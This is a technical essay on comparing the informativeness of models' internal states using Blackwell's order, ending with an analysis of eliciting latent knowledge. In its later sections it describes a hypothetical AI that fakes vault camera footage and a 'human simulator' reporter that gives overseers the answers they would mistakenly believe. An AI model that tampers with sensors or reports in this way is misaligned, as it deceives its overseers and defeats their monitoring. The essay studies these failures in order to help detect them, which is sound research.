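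The objection still holds for Flint's robot vacuum cleaner. If the decoder is unrestricted, the robot's recordings are at least as valuable as any understanding computed from them for every class of decisions, even one that contains only decisions about manipulating people. The understanding can rank above the recordings only if the decoder is limited.

### Overseers who misread the evidence

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the overseer updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. People often don't, and a better model can then make them worse off. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) illustrates this with a gamble that gains 20 in state 1 and loses 30 in state 0. The prior is 1/2, and the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of state 1 is above 3/5.

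Suppose first that the overseer overreacts. A signal either rules out state 1 or raises its probability to 9/16. Neither outcome justifies the gamble, so the signal is worth nothing to someone who updates correctly. An overseer who reads 9/16 as 5/8 takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average. The 9/16 outcome occurs eight times out of nine, so having the signal lowers this overseer's expected payoff by about 1.67.

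Underreaction is milder. Suppose the overseer's belief is always halfway between the prior and the correct posterior. With one model, the correct posterior is 0 a third of the time and 3/4 the rest of the time. A better model splits the 3/4 case into two equally likely posteriors, 5/8 and 7/8.

| Correct posterior | Overseer's belief | Takes the gamble? | Average gain if taken |
|---|---|---|---|
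| 3/4 | 5/8 | Yes | 7.5 |
| 5/8 | 9/16 | No | 1.25 |
| 7/8 | 11/16 | Yes | 13.75 |

At a posterior of 0, the overseer rightly declines. The first model is worth 2/3 × 7.5 = 5, and the better model is worth only 1/3 × 13.75, or about 4.58, because the overseer wrongly declines the gamble at 5/8. Someone who updated correctly would get 5 from either model.

Whitmeyer draws on earlier results that distinguish the effect of having some information from the effect of having more. Someone who underreacts in this way never does worse with a signal than without one, but there is no limit to how much someone can lose by overreacting. So a cautious overseer should prefer any model to no model, but might still lose from upgrading to a more informative one.

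His main theorem covers rules that distort each correct posterior in a fixed way, whichever experiment produced it. Bayes' rule is the only one of these under which a more informative experiment never hurts and always helps in some decision. With two states, there are other rules under which better information never hurts. For example, an overseer who treats every probability above 95% as 95%, and every one below 5% as 5%, is never hurt by better information, but gains nothing from evidence that only moves a probability from 97% to 99%. With three or more states, the only continuous rules under which better information never hurts are Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind.

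Yang and Yang add that garbling still has a matching class of value functions under some other updating rules, which amount to Bayes' rule with the beliefs relabelled. That class is the set of ordinary decision problems only under Bayes' rule itself.

An overseer can avoid the problem by supplying only the payoffs and having a program compute the posterior and choose the action. If people will make the decisions themselves, the ranking of two models' internal states doesn't settle which model to give them, and it would be better to test the models with those people.

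*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an overseer who has no prior over how common each state is but sees enough signals to know exactly how often each signal occurs. The overseer takes a single action for the whole population and judges it by its worst average payoff across all mixtures of states that fit those frequencies. P is at least as good as Q for this overseer exactly when Q = PΓ for some matrix Γ, which may have negative entries.

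This ranks more pairs than Blackwell's order does. The negative entries that prevented A from simulating C no longer matter, and A, B and C all tie. Suppose the overseer is deciding how many guards to hire for a large chain of vaults, a share r of which have been robbed. A's signal is "gone" for 0.1 + 0.8r of the vaults and C's is "gone" for 0.5r, so the overseer can calculate r exactly from either frequency.

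One of Rosenthal's examples compares two experiments on three states. The first identifies one state with certainty but can't separate the other two. The second is noisy, and two of its three signals each leave two states possible, but one can still work out how common each state is from the signal frequencies. The first experiment therefore ranks strictly below the second, although the two are incomparable in Blackwell's order.

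A, B and C tie only when the overseer has unlimited data. If half the vaults have been robbed, an overseer with B needs about 2.8 times as many recordings as one with A to estimate r equally precisely. None of this helps the overseer decide whether to raise the alarm at a particular vault.

### From good performance to internal states

An overseer who can't read a model's internal states might try to infer what they contain from the model's performance. If the model does well on enough different questions, perhaps its internal state must hold the relevant information. A version of this idea comes from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, devices that control a system as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. They argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the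 system, meaning that its structure mirrors the system's.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. A regulator that is more complicated than necessary can be just as successful without being a model. Success here means making outcomes as predictable as possible, so a regulator that always produces the same disastrous outcome counts as fully successful. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their tasks without any apparent internal model.

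*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a stronger version of the theorem, known as the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. The regulator observes data about a system, stores an internal state, and only then learns which decision problem it faces. It has to choose an action using the stored state. If it always chooses optimally across a rich enough set of problems, its internal state must distinguish any two observations that support different posteriors about the system. If it also stores nothing unnecessary, its state distinguishes only those observations.

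*Natural Abstraction* gives a short proof in Blackwell's terms. Suppose two observations support different posteriors, p and q, but leave a regulator in the same internal state. The regulator must choose between two actions. In each state s of the world, the first has payoff p(s) divided by the length of p (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the second has payoff q(s) divided by the length of q. The first action has the strictly higher expected payoff under p, and the second under q. Because the regulator can't tell the two observations apart, it will make the wrong choice after one of them.

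The proof is valid, but each of its premises is doubtful for a language model. One premise is that the model stores its internal state before it receives the question. If the question comes first, the model can extract the answer as it processes the document, and its later internal states need to hold little else. If the overseer puts the question after the document, the internal states at the document's positions can't depend on the question. But the model can use all of those states when it answers, through attention, so the stored state in the proof is the full set of them.

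That collection normally preserves the entire document, so the premise about storing nothing unnecessary also fails. The internal states distinguish all observations with different posteriors, but so would those of an untrained network. Good performance therefore adds nothing to what an unrestricted decoder could learn from these states. It does show that the rest of the trained network can extract the answers, which is evidence about usable information.

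Another premise is that the model chooses optimally, but real models are at best close to optimal. Suppose two equally common observations support theft probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, and a model has the same internal state for both. On the scale used for the informativeness gap, this lowers its score on these observations by at most 0.01 in any decision. So an overseer who finds that a model scores within 0.01 of the best possible score can't conclude that it distinguishes the two observations.

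For each pair of posteriors, the questions also have to include one that separates them. A finite test may lack such a question for some pairs, as it did for 0.41 and 0.49 when the model reported 0.45 instead of either. The overseer can conclude only that the model preserves the distinctions that affect the best answers to the questions asked.

Even when every premise holds, the internal state need not be a posterior in any readable sense, a point on which *Natural Abstraction* disagrees with Wentworth. The argument shows how the model must group its observations, but the labels of the groups are arbitrary, and two systems with different posteriors can require the same grouping. The model must also choose the right action for each group, and the part that does this can hold the information about what each label means for the system, so an overseer who had only the stored state would still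 need a decoder. According to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, neither the original theorem nor the post's extension of it reveals anything about a regulator's internal structure.

Memory limits make the inference harder still. If a model has fewer internal states than there are distinct posteriors, it has to merge some of them, and which ones it should merge depends on the payoffs. *Natural Abstraction* shows that every way of sorting observations into groups is optimal for some payoffs. The same information can be worth keeping for different goals if they all depend on the same limited set of outcomes, and the post constructs worlds where this happens. It does not establish which realistic environments are like this.

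Even a single goal can lead models of different sizes to keep unrelated information. In a version of one of the post's examples, a thief will enter a vault through one of three doors on one of four nights, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The overseer can guard one door every night, which gains 4 if it is the right door, or guard all the doors on one night, which gains 5 if it is the right night. A model with three internal states does best by tracking the door, for an average of 4. If it tracked the night instead, the overseer could guard the right night only three-quarters of the time, for an average of 3.75. A model with four internal states should track the night, for an average of 5. The larger model's state contains no information about the door, and the smaller model's state contains none about the night, so neither model dominates the other, although each is the best possible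 model of its size for the same goal.

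## What both models know and what only one knows

Neither A nor C can replace the other, but their knowledge overlaps because both carry evidence about the same diamond. An overseer might ask how much they share and what knowledge would be lost by retiring either one. In Blackwell's terms, their shared knowledge is the most informative signal that can be made from either model alone. Their combined knowledge is at least as informative as the weakest experiment that dominates both.

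### The best common garbling

A *common garbling* of two experiments is a garbling of each. The best one, if it exists, dominates all the others.

We can find it using the picture of alarm rules from the proof of Blackwell's theorem, where x is again the probability of a false alarm and y is the probability of a correct one. A's rules fill a parallelogram with a corner at (0.1, 0.9), and C's fill one with a corner at (0, 0.5). Someone with a common garbling can use only rules that lie in both parallelograms. The upper edge of this overlap follows A's line y = 9x from (0, 0) to (1/17, 9/17), where it meets C's line y = 0.5 + 0.5x, and then follows C's line to (1, 1).

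Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) explain in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that, with two states, such an overlap always belongs to some experiment. For A and C, it is this experiment.

| State of the world | "present" | "gone" |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 16/17 | 1/17 |
| Diamond gone | 8/17 | 9/17 |

With even prior odds, the signal is "gone" with probability 5/17, which gives a posterior of 0.1 for "present", the same as after A's "gone". It is "present" with probability 12/17, which gives a posterior of 2/3, the same as after C's "present". Someone with A can produce this signal by passing on 10 of every 17 "gone" signals and changing the rest to "present". Someone with C can produce it by passing on every "gone" signal and changing one of every 17 "present" signals to "gone".

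The common garbling contains neither C's proof of theft nor A's strong evidence that the diamond is safe. It scores about 0.735 in the guessing game, lower than either model.

### The least upper bound

The *least upper bound* of two experiments dominates both, and every experiment that dominates both also dominates it. With two states, we can find it by drawing the smallest convex shape that contains both parallelograms. For A and C, the upper edge of this shape runs through (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 1), and each straight segment of the edge represents one signal.

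| State of the world | "certainly gone" | "probably gone" | "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Diamond gone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The three signals give posteriors for "present" of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and occur with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Merging the first two signals gives A, and merging the last two gives C. Neither model has a posterior of 0.2, the threshold where their curves S cross.

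In any yes-or-no decision, the least upper bound is worth the same as the better of the two models. It can be worth more than either when there are more than two actions. Suppose the overseer must guess whether the diamond is there and decide whether to raise the alarm that loses 19 when it is false. Together, the two decisions are worth 0.9 with A, 1 with C and 1.15 with the least upper bound.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) show in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* that, for two calibrated models, the informativeness gap of the first over the second equals the gap of their least upper bound over the second. So someone who already has C can gain at most 0.233 by switching to the bound, the same maximum as by switching to A.

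### Reading both models at once

An overseer who runs both models on the same footage sees both signals. Together, the signals are at least as informative as the least upper bound, and often more informative, depending on how the models' errors are related. C detects half of all thefts and A misses one in ten, but the two tables don't show whether C detects the thefts that A misses.

| Thefts that C detects | Posteriors for "present" from both signals | Value when guessing | Bits about the diamond |
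|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones that A also detects | 0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.585 |
| Independent of A's errors | 0, 0.18, 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.671 |
| All the ones that A misses, and some others | 0, 0.17, 1 | 0.95 | 0.805 |

In the first row, the two signals together are equivalent to the least upper bound. This holds in general for two states, according to *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021). The paper considers a decision maker who knows each source's table but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the highest payoff guaranteed under every possible correlation. With two states, that payoff is the value of the least upper bound.

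So in a yes-or-no decision, this cautious overseer can use the better model and ignore the other. For a decision with more actions, de Oliveira and colleagues put the actions in order, treat each step from one to the next as a yes-or-no decision, and use the best source for each step. The overseer who has to guess and also set the alarm can use A for the guess and C for the alarm, which gives 1.15 however the errors are related. With two states and n actions, the overseer needs at most n - 1 sources for the best guarantee.

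The guarantee is most useful for sources that nobody has observed together. An overseer who has both models can usually run them on the same recordings and, if the true outcomes are known, estimate the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ignoring C would lower the value of the guess from 0.925 to 0.9.

### Why three states are different

The constructions for A and C rely on the fact that, with two states, yes-or-no decisions are enough to establish dominance and every overlap or convex hull of the parallelograms corresponds to some experiment. Both properties can fail with three states.

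Bertschinger and Rauh show the first failure with an example that fits the vault if the diamond may be genuine, swapped for a copy, or missing. Model M identifies the state half the time and is blank otherwise. Model N always names one of the two false states, chosen at random. M is at least as good as N in every yes-or-no decision. But suppose the overseer must bet against one of the three states, gaining 1 if that state is false and losing 5 if it is true. With N, the overseer always wins, for a payoff of 1. With M, they win half the time and expect to lose 1 after a blank, for an average of 0 at even odds. (The paper gives -2 for M, which appears to be a slip.)

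For the second failure, Bertschinger and Rauh use two experiments with three signals each, here called H and J.

| State of the world | H: 1 | H: 2 | H: 3 | J: 1 | J: 2 | J: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Missing | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Signals with the same number rule out the same state in both models, but they make different remaining states more likely. Suppose all the states are equally likely before the signal. Signal 1 then rules out "copy" in both models, but "missing" becomes twice as likely as "genuine" with H and half as likely with J.

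One common garbling answers "yes" with probability 5/6 if the diamond is genuine and 1/3 otherwise. Someone with H can produce it by answering "yes" half the time after signal 1, always after signal 2 and never after signal 3. Someone with J can produce it by answering "yes" always after signal 1 and half the time after signal 2. Each answer comes up half the time. After "yes", the probabilities that the diamond is genuine, a copy or missing are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. After "no", they are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. A second common garbling does the same for "copy".

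A best common garbling would have to dominate both of these yes-or-no garblings. Its posteriors would also have to be averages of H's three posteriors and of J's. If we plot posteriors as points, H's and J's form two triangles, and the best common garbling's posteriors would have to lie in the hexagon where they overlap. The four posteriors of the two yes-or-no garblings are all corners of this hexagon, and a corner is never an average of other points in the hexagon. The best common garbling would therefore have to produce each of the four posteriors with probability at least one half. These probabilities would add up to at least 2, which is impossible, so H and J have no best common garbling.

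Least upper bounds can fail to exist for the same reason. H and J each dominate both yes-or-no garblings, so if the two garblings had a least upper bound, H and J would dominate it too. It would then be a common garbling of H and J that dominates both yes-or-no garblings, and we have just seen that there isn't one.

A *lattice* is an order in which every pair of elements has both a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Blackwell's order is a lattice for two states but not for three or more, and Bertschinger and Rauh thought that few people were aware of this failure. One consequence, in the work of de Oliveira and colleagues, is that the worst correlation between two sources can depend on the decision when there are three or more states.

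### Redundant and unique information

We can ask how much information the models share even when there is no best common garbling. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) defines the *redundant information* in several sources as the largest mutual information that any common garbling of them has with the state. The *union information* is the smallest mutual information with the state that any experiment dominating all the sources can have. A source's *unique information* is its mutual information with the state minus the redundant information.

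For A and C at even odds, the best common garbling and the least upper bound give these amounts directly.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information in A | 0.531 |
| Information in C | 0.311 |
| Redundant information | 0.214 |
| Unique information in A | 0.317 |
| Unique information in C | 0.097 |
| Union information | 0.585 |

About two thirds of C's information is redundant, compared with two fifths of A's. Kolchinsky proves that a source has no unique information relative to another exactly when the other source dominates it. Both A and C have some unique information, which again shows that they are incomparable.

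These quantities do not add up like the sizes of overlapping sets. Adding the information in A to the information in C and subtracting the redundancy gives 0.628 bits, but the union information is 0.585 bits. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the two would be equal. Kolchinsky shows that this assumption conflicts with several reasonable requirements when there are three or more sources, and defines redundancy and union information separately.

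What an overseer loses by keeping A and retiring C can therefore be measured in two ways. C's unique information is 0.097 bits, but the least upper bound has only 0.054 bits more than A. The second amount, which Kolchinsky calls the information *excluded* from A, seems more relevant here because it measures what A would need to match C in every decision. Neither amount includes *synergy*, the extra information the overseer could get by reading both signals together. For A and C, synergy is between 0 and 0.22 bits, depending on how their errors are related.

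For H and J, redundant information is well defined but describes less. When the states are equally likely, one common garbling has three equally likely signals, each of which lowers the probability of a different state to 1/9. It carries 0.193 bits, the most of any common garbling, while H and J each carry 0.667. Another common garbling has three signals, each of which raises the probability of a different state to 5/9. It carries only 0.149 bits, but someone who has to name the state will be right 5/9 of the time with it and 4/9 of the time with the first. Without a best common garbling, the largest shared part therefore depends on the decision, and using bits to choose it is a convention.

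The amount of redundant information can also jump when probabilities change only slightly. Suppose the state of the world is a pair of thermometer readings, each "high" or "low" with equal probability, and each of two models records one thermometer. If the thermometers always agree, the redundant information is one bit. If they disagree even once in a thousand readings, it is zero. With that same rate of disagreement, the redundant information is about 0.99 bits if the state is the first thermometer's reading alone. Kolchinsky proves that such jumps cannot occur when the state has only two values.

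The definition also works with orders other than Blackwell's. An earlier version by other researchers required a common signal to be a deterministic function of each source. It gives zero whenever every combination of signals and states is possible, so it is useless for most noisy data. *Orders between Channels and Implications for Partial Information Decomposition* (Gomes and Figueiredo, 2023) adds three more measures based on other orders. *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* proposes asking about one state at a time, such as whether the diamond is genuine. Each question has two answers, so the order is a lattice again.

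Calculating redundant information means maximizing a convex function over a many-sided region, which Kolchinsky does by checking every corner. This works for small tables, but an overseer would first have to sort a network's internal states into a few groups. Union information is easier to calculate because it is a standard minimization problem.

### Natural latents

Redundant information is about a fact that the overseer has chosen. Another approach is to look for a variable inside one model that must also be present, in some form, inside another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee the second model contains the variable in some form.

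Two idealized agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include the same observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the footage from two cameras. Each model also has a *latent variable*, a quantity that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain the observables. Alice's and Bob's latents may be completely different, but the agents must agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. The latents must also meet two conditions.

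- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, suppose two cameras film different walls of the vault. Either film shows whether the lights are on, and nothing else in one film helps to predict the other. The state of the lights is then a natural latent.

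Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Given a value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Alice's latent can still be calculated from either one, with the same result. Two independent quantities are certain to be equal only if both are constant, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

Alice gets this guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Bob might use X₁ as his latent, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

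The theorem also has an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits, and X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether the majority were heads or tails, and flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

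### Translation and dominance

If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, then Bob's latent dominates Alice's as a signal about any fact, because a function is a kernel. This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary Blackwell comparison in that the overseer doesn't have to specify the states of the world first. But it covers only one variable, and Alice's internal state may contain much other information that Bob's doesn't.

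The theorem also assumes that the agents agree, which is a bigger limitation for comparing knowledge. If a new model predicts the footage better than an old one, the two give it different probabilities, and the theorem doesn't apply. When the theorem does apply, neither agent is better at predicting these observables. They may disagree about other things, but the theorem doesn't show which one is right.

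The theorem also does not show that the variable is easy to read. Bob's latent may be a complete copy of X₁, which is roughly what an untrained language model keeps of its prompt. Alice's natural latent is a function of this copy, but only because anyone could calculate it from X₁.

It is unclear how often natural latents exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some value that each of them determines. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, that value has to be constant, so an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. A little noise in both cameras therefore rules out an exact natural latent for the vault's lights.

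Approximate natural latents are more plausible. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the temperature of a gas, which can be estimated from any sizeable part of it, and the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times. For the die, they group the rolls into two observables, the first 500 and the last 500, because their error bound worsens with more observables. In both examples, the same information is available in many places. A fact that leaves evidence in only one place fails the redundancy condition. For example, if only one camera covers the diamond, the diamond's location is not a natural latent of the two films. One model is likely to know this kind of fact and another to miss it.

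Wentworth and Lorell argue that people seem to converge on similar concepts, as do separately trained neural networks. They point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, and that researchers have had some success merging parts of different networks. This is evidence of convergence, but it does not show that natural latents are the reason.

Approximate agreement between the agents may not be enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post, describes a million-bit channel. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so only about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's position. Yet Alice's natural latent is the full million bits and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions with errors of around a billionth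 of a bit.

The post suggests a partial fix, in which the latent is a fresh random draw of each observable given the others. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. A similar bound holds for other pairs of agents, but it weakens as the number of observables grows.

Some commenters doubted that this was a flaw. They argued that Alice and Bob's concepts shouldn't be expected to match, because the two expect very different things from the channel, and that a small amount of evidence can reasonably change how someone understands a system. One commenter added that two AI models trained on slightly different data may not differ in this way. If so, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the post uses to measure closeness, is the wrong measure for deciding when two models agree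 well enough to translate between them. The post leaves open which measure would be right.

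## Eliciting latent knowledge as a problem of choosing the right garbling

Natural latents might help translate between two models, but eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires translating one model's internal state into plain answers about facts the overseer can't check. If the internal state is informative enough, some decoder can produce the right answers. The difficulty is getting training to find that decoder instead of another one that scores just as well.

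### A predictor and two reporters

In Christiano and colleagues' original, more detailed vault story, an AI system also operates the building's defences. It considers many sequences of actions, and for each one a *predictor* uses the camera footage so far to predict the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best. The actions may be too complicated for anyone to understand. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and let the thief take the real one. The predicted footage shows a safe diamond in both cases.

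To predict the faked footage correctly, the predictor has to infer that something will happen to the camera. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations that people can't judge.

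Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it in human terms. If the predictor's state represents what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state and reports what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters agree whenever the person would be right, but when the footage would fool a person, the human simulator gives the person's mistaken answer. This requires no intention to deceive, because imitating human judgments is a good way to earn reward in training.

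### Two decoders for the same internal state

In Blackwell's terms, each reporter is a kernel that turns the predictor's internal state into an answer, so both reporters' answers are garblings of the same experiment. This restatement and the example below are ours, and Christiano and colleagues don't use Blackwell's order. The human simulator in effect reduces the internal state to the footage before answering, so its answers can't contain more information about the diamond than the footage does.

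The overseer can also see the predictor's input, which includes the planned actions. With an unrestricted decoder, that input would be at least as informative as the predictor's state. The predictor has an advantage only because it can predict the actions' effects and the overseer can't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone sends all its laser measurements to a person who can't interpret them. In the example below, we therefore assume the overseer can use only the footage.

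Suppose the diamond is present in 90% of cases, visibly gone in 9%, and gone but shown as present by a faked camera image in 1%. The predictor's internal state is different in each case.

| State of the world | Prior | Footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.90 | Diamond | "present" | "present" |
| Visibly gone | 0.09 | Empty stand | "gone" | "gone" |
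| Gone behind a faked image | 0.01 | Diamond | "gone" | "present" |

People can correctly label the untampered cases, and both reporters get all of these right. Across all cases, the direct translator is always right, but the human simulator misses the 1% with a faked image. If each miss carries a loss of 1,000, relying on the human simulator gives an average loss of 10 per case.

An overseer who knew they had the human simulator could reduce this loss. After the answer "present", the probability of a theft is 1/91. If visiting the vault costs 5 and prevents the loss, visiting after every "present" costs 0.91 × 5 = 4.55 on average. But the overseer can't choose the best response to a signal without knowing its table, and they can't tell which reporter they have from the training scores, which are the same for both.

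The reporters differ only slightly in mutual information, since the direct translator's answers carry 0.47 bits about whether the diamond is there and the human simulator's carry 0.39. But the difference is large when measured by deficiency. The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a faked image, so any attempt to imitate the direct translator from that answer has an error of at least 0.5 in one of those states, no matter how rare tampering is.

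The predictor's state separates a real diamond from a faked image and the footage doesn't, so the state is worth more than the footage for some decisions. A decoder that achieves this extra value must exist. But training selects a decoder by its score on labelled cases, which don't determine what it does on other cases. In this example, only one kind of internal state has no correct label, so two yes-or-no decoders get perfect scores. With 20 such kinds, more than a million decoders would.

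Labelling the remaining cases from the footage would make matters worse, because people would label the faked images "present". The human simulator would then score 100% and the direct translator 99%. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator.

### What training on answers can't guarantee

Friedl and colleagues formalize this worry as a theorem. They describe a model's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of facts, decisions and payoffs in which arrows show what depends on what. A fact is *latent* for someone if they don't observe it directly when they decide. The payoff used in training can depend only on what the developers observe, so it can't depend directly on a fact that is latent for them.

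An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes be honest but wrong. Under some technical conditions, the two properties coincide if the model is capable enough and its observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers is therefore a natural way to try to produce an honest model.

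Honest answers in this sense can be much less informative than the internal state behind them. When thefts were rare, for example, Model A's "gone" signal meant only a 1-in-12 chance of a theft, so an honest reporter for A would answer "present" every night. These answers would be useless even to an overseer who would send a guard for a 1-in-12 chance. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models usually state facts instead of probabilities. *Proper scoring rules*, which reward forecasters for reporting their real probabilities, would avoid the problem, but using them requires knowing the true outcome.

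In training, an *evaluator* rewards answers that match its own best guess. The theorem's version of the human simulator is the *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would consider true.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can predict, every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest, because it repeats those mistakes.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This assumes that the training method is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training.

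To prove the second result, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. A model that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation performs optimally in training, so an indifferent method might produce it. This model gives the mistaken answer whenever the evaluator would be mistaken.

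This proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference. It shows that a dishonest model is possible, not that one is likely. The paper's abstract states the conclusion more broadly, saying that no strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. But a method can use only a model's answers as feedback and still favour one of two equally good models, for instance because it tends to find simpler functions first. Formally, a method is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce either model. The theorem is therefore partly about what developers can be sure of, and evidence about which reporters training tends to find could undermine its assumption.

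The theorem does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider the case where these variables differ central to ELK. A predictor that represents the vault as a collection of atoms may have nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond", so even the direct translator may be very complicated.

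### Choosing a reporter by how it works

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters compute those answers. They considered several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and found a way each could fail.

- **Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to translate a few concepts. But the translation can become longer than the model of human reasoning if the predictor's picture of the world is detailed enough.
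- **Computing time.** The human simulator has to reason its way from the footage to a belief, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But reading a very large predictor may take longer than simulating a person.
- **Reading late results.** The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the footage, so a penalty for using its later results should hurt the human simulator. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. A reporter could see early on that people will believe the diamond is safe, and answer "present" without waiting to find out whether it is.

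The first two penalties resemble the limits on program length and running time in L-knowledge. So there may be a short, fast program that reads the truth and an even shorter, faster one that imitates people.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show how often it would fail in practice. If they had to oversee a powerful model at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged for tampering. This would work if at least one reporter was a direct translator, though the overseer would still have to handle false alarms.

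### Having information and using it

Christiano's view of knowledge is narrower than Blackwell's order would suggest, since it counts only facts that a model uses to lower its loss, the error that training minimizes. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a model knows something, including a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions for that reason. They leave doubtful cases to human judgment and don't offer the list as a definition.

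If a fact changes a model's behaviour through its internal computation, some of the model's internal states must carry information about that fact. But internal states can also carry information that doesn't affect behaviour. For example, two predictors might have identical internal states up to some layer, after which one uses the signs of tampering and the other ignores them. Blackwell dominance ranks those identical states as equal, but on Christiano's view, perhaps only the first predictor knows about the tampering.

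Which notion an overseer needs depends on what they are worried about. If they fear that the system will exploit a weakness in the camera, they mainly need the facts its plans rely on. If they want the best evidence about the diamond, they should also want facts that the predictor has recorded but doesn't use. Knowing about a theft that never affects any footage doesn't help predict footage, but it matters a great deal to the diamond's owner.

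*Two challenges for ELK*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the further difficulty of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. A predictor might represent both where the diamond is and what the guard believes about it. Because guards are usually right, the guard's belief is also informative, and a probe trained on ordinary nights might find that belief instead of the predictor's own. The human simulator is an extreme case of the same confusion.

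### What a dominance test could add

An overseer could use Blackwell's order to test whether a reporter's answers add information to the footage, by comparing the footage alone with the footage and answers together. The human simulator's answers add nothing, because anyone can work them out from the footage, so a reporter that passes this test can't be a pure human simulator. The direct translator passes because its answers and the footage together identify all three states.

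However, passing doesn't show that the reporter is honest. A reporter that always swapped "present" and "gone" would be exactly as informative as the direct translator, because Blackwell's order doesn't depend on what the signals are called. The overseer would also need to know that the reporter uses the words with their usual meanings.

The larger problem is how to run the test at all. One proposed shortcut is to reward reporters that give different answers in situations with the same footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss this idea, which was among the proposals for a contest the center held in early 2022. The center's counterexample is a reporter that randomly picks one of the situations a person would consider possible, using details of the predictor's state as the source of randomness.

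In our example, such a reporter could answer "gone" at random in 1 in 91 of the cases where the footage shows a diamond, which is as often as the direct translator answers "gone" in those cases. Each combination of footage and answer is then equally frequent for both reporters, so no statistic based only on footage and answers can tell them apart. But the direct translator's warnings are always right, while the random ones are right once in 91 times. To tell the reporters apart, the overseer has to find out what really happened in cases where the footage shows a diamond.

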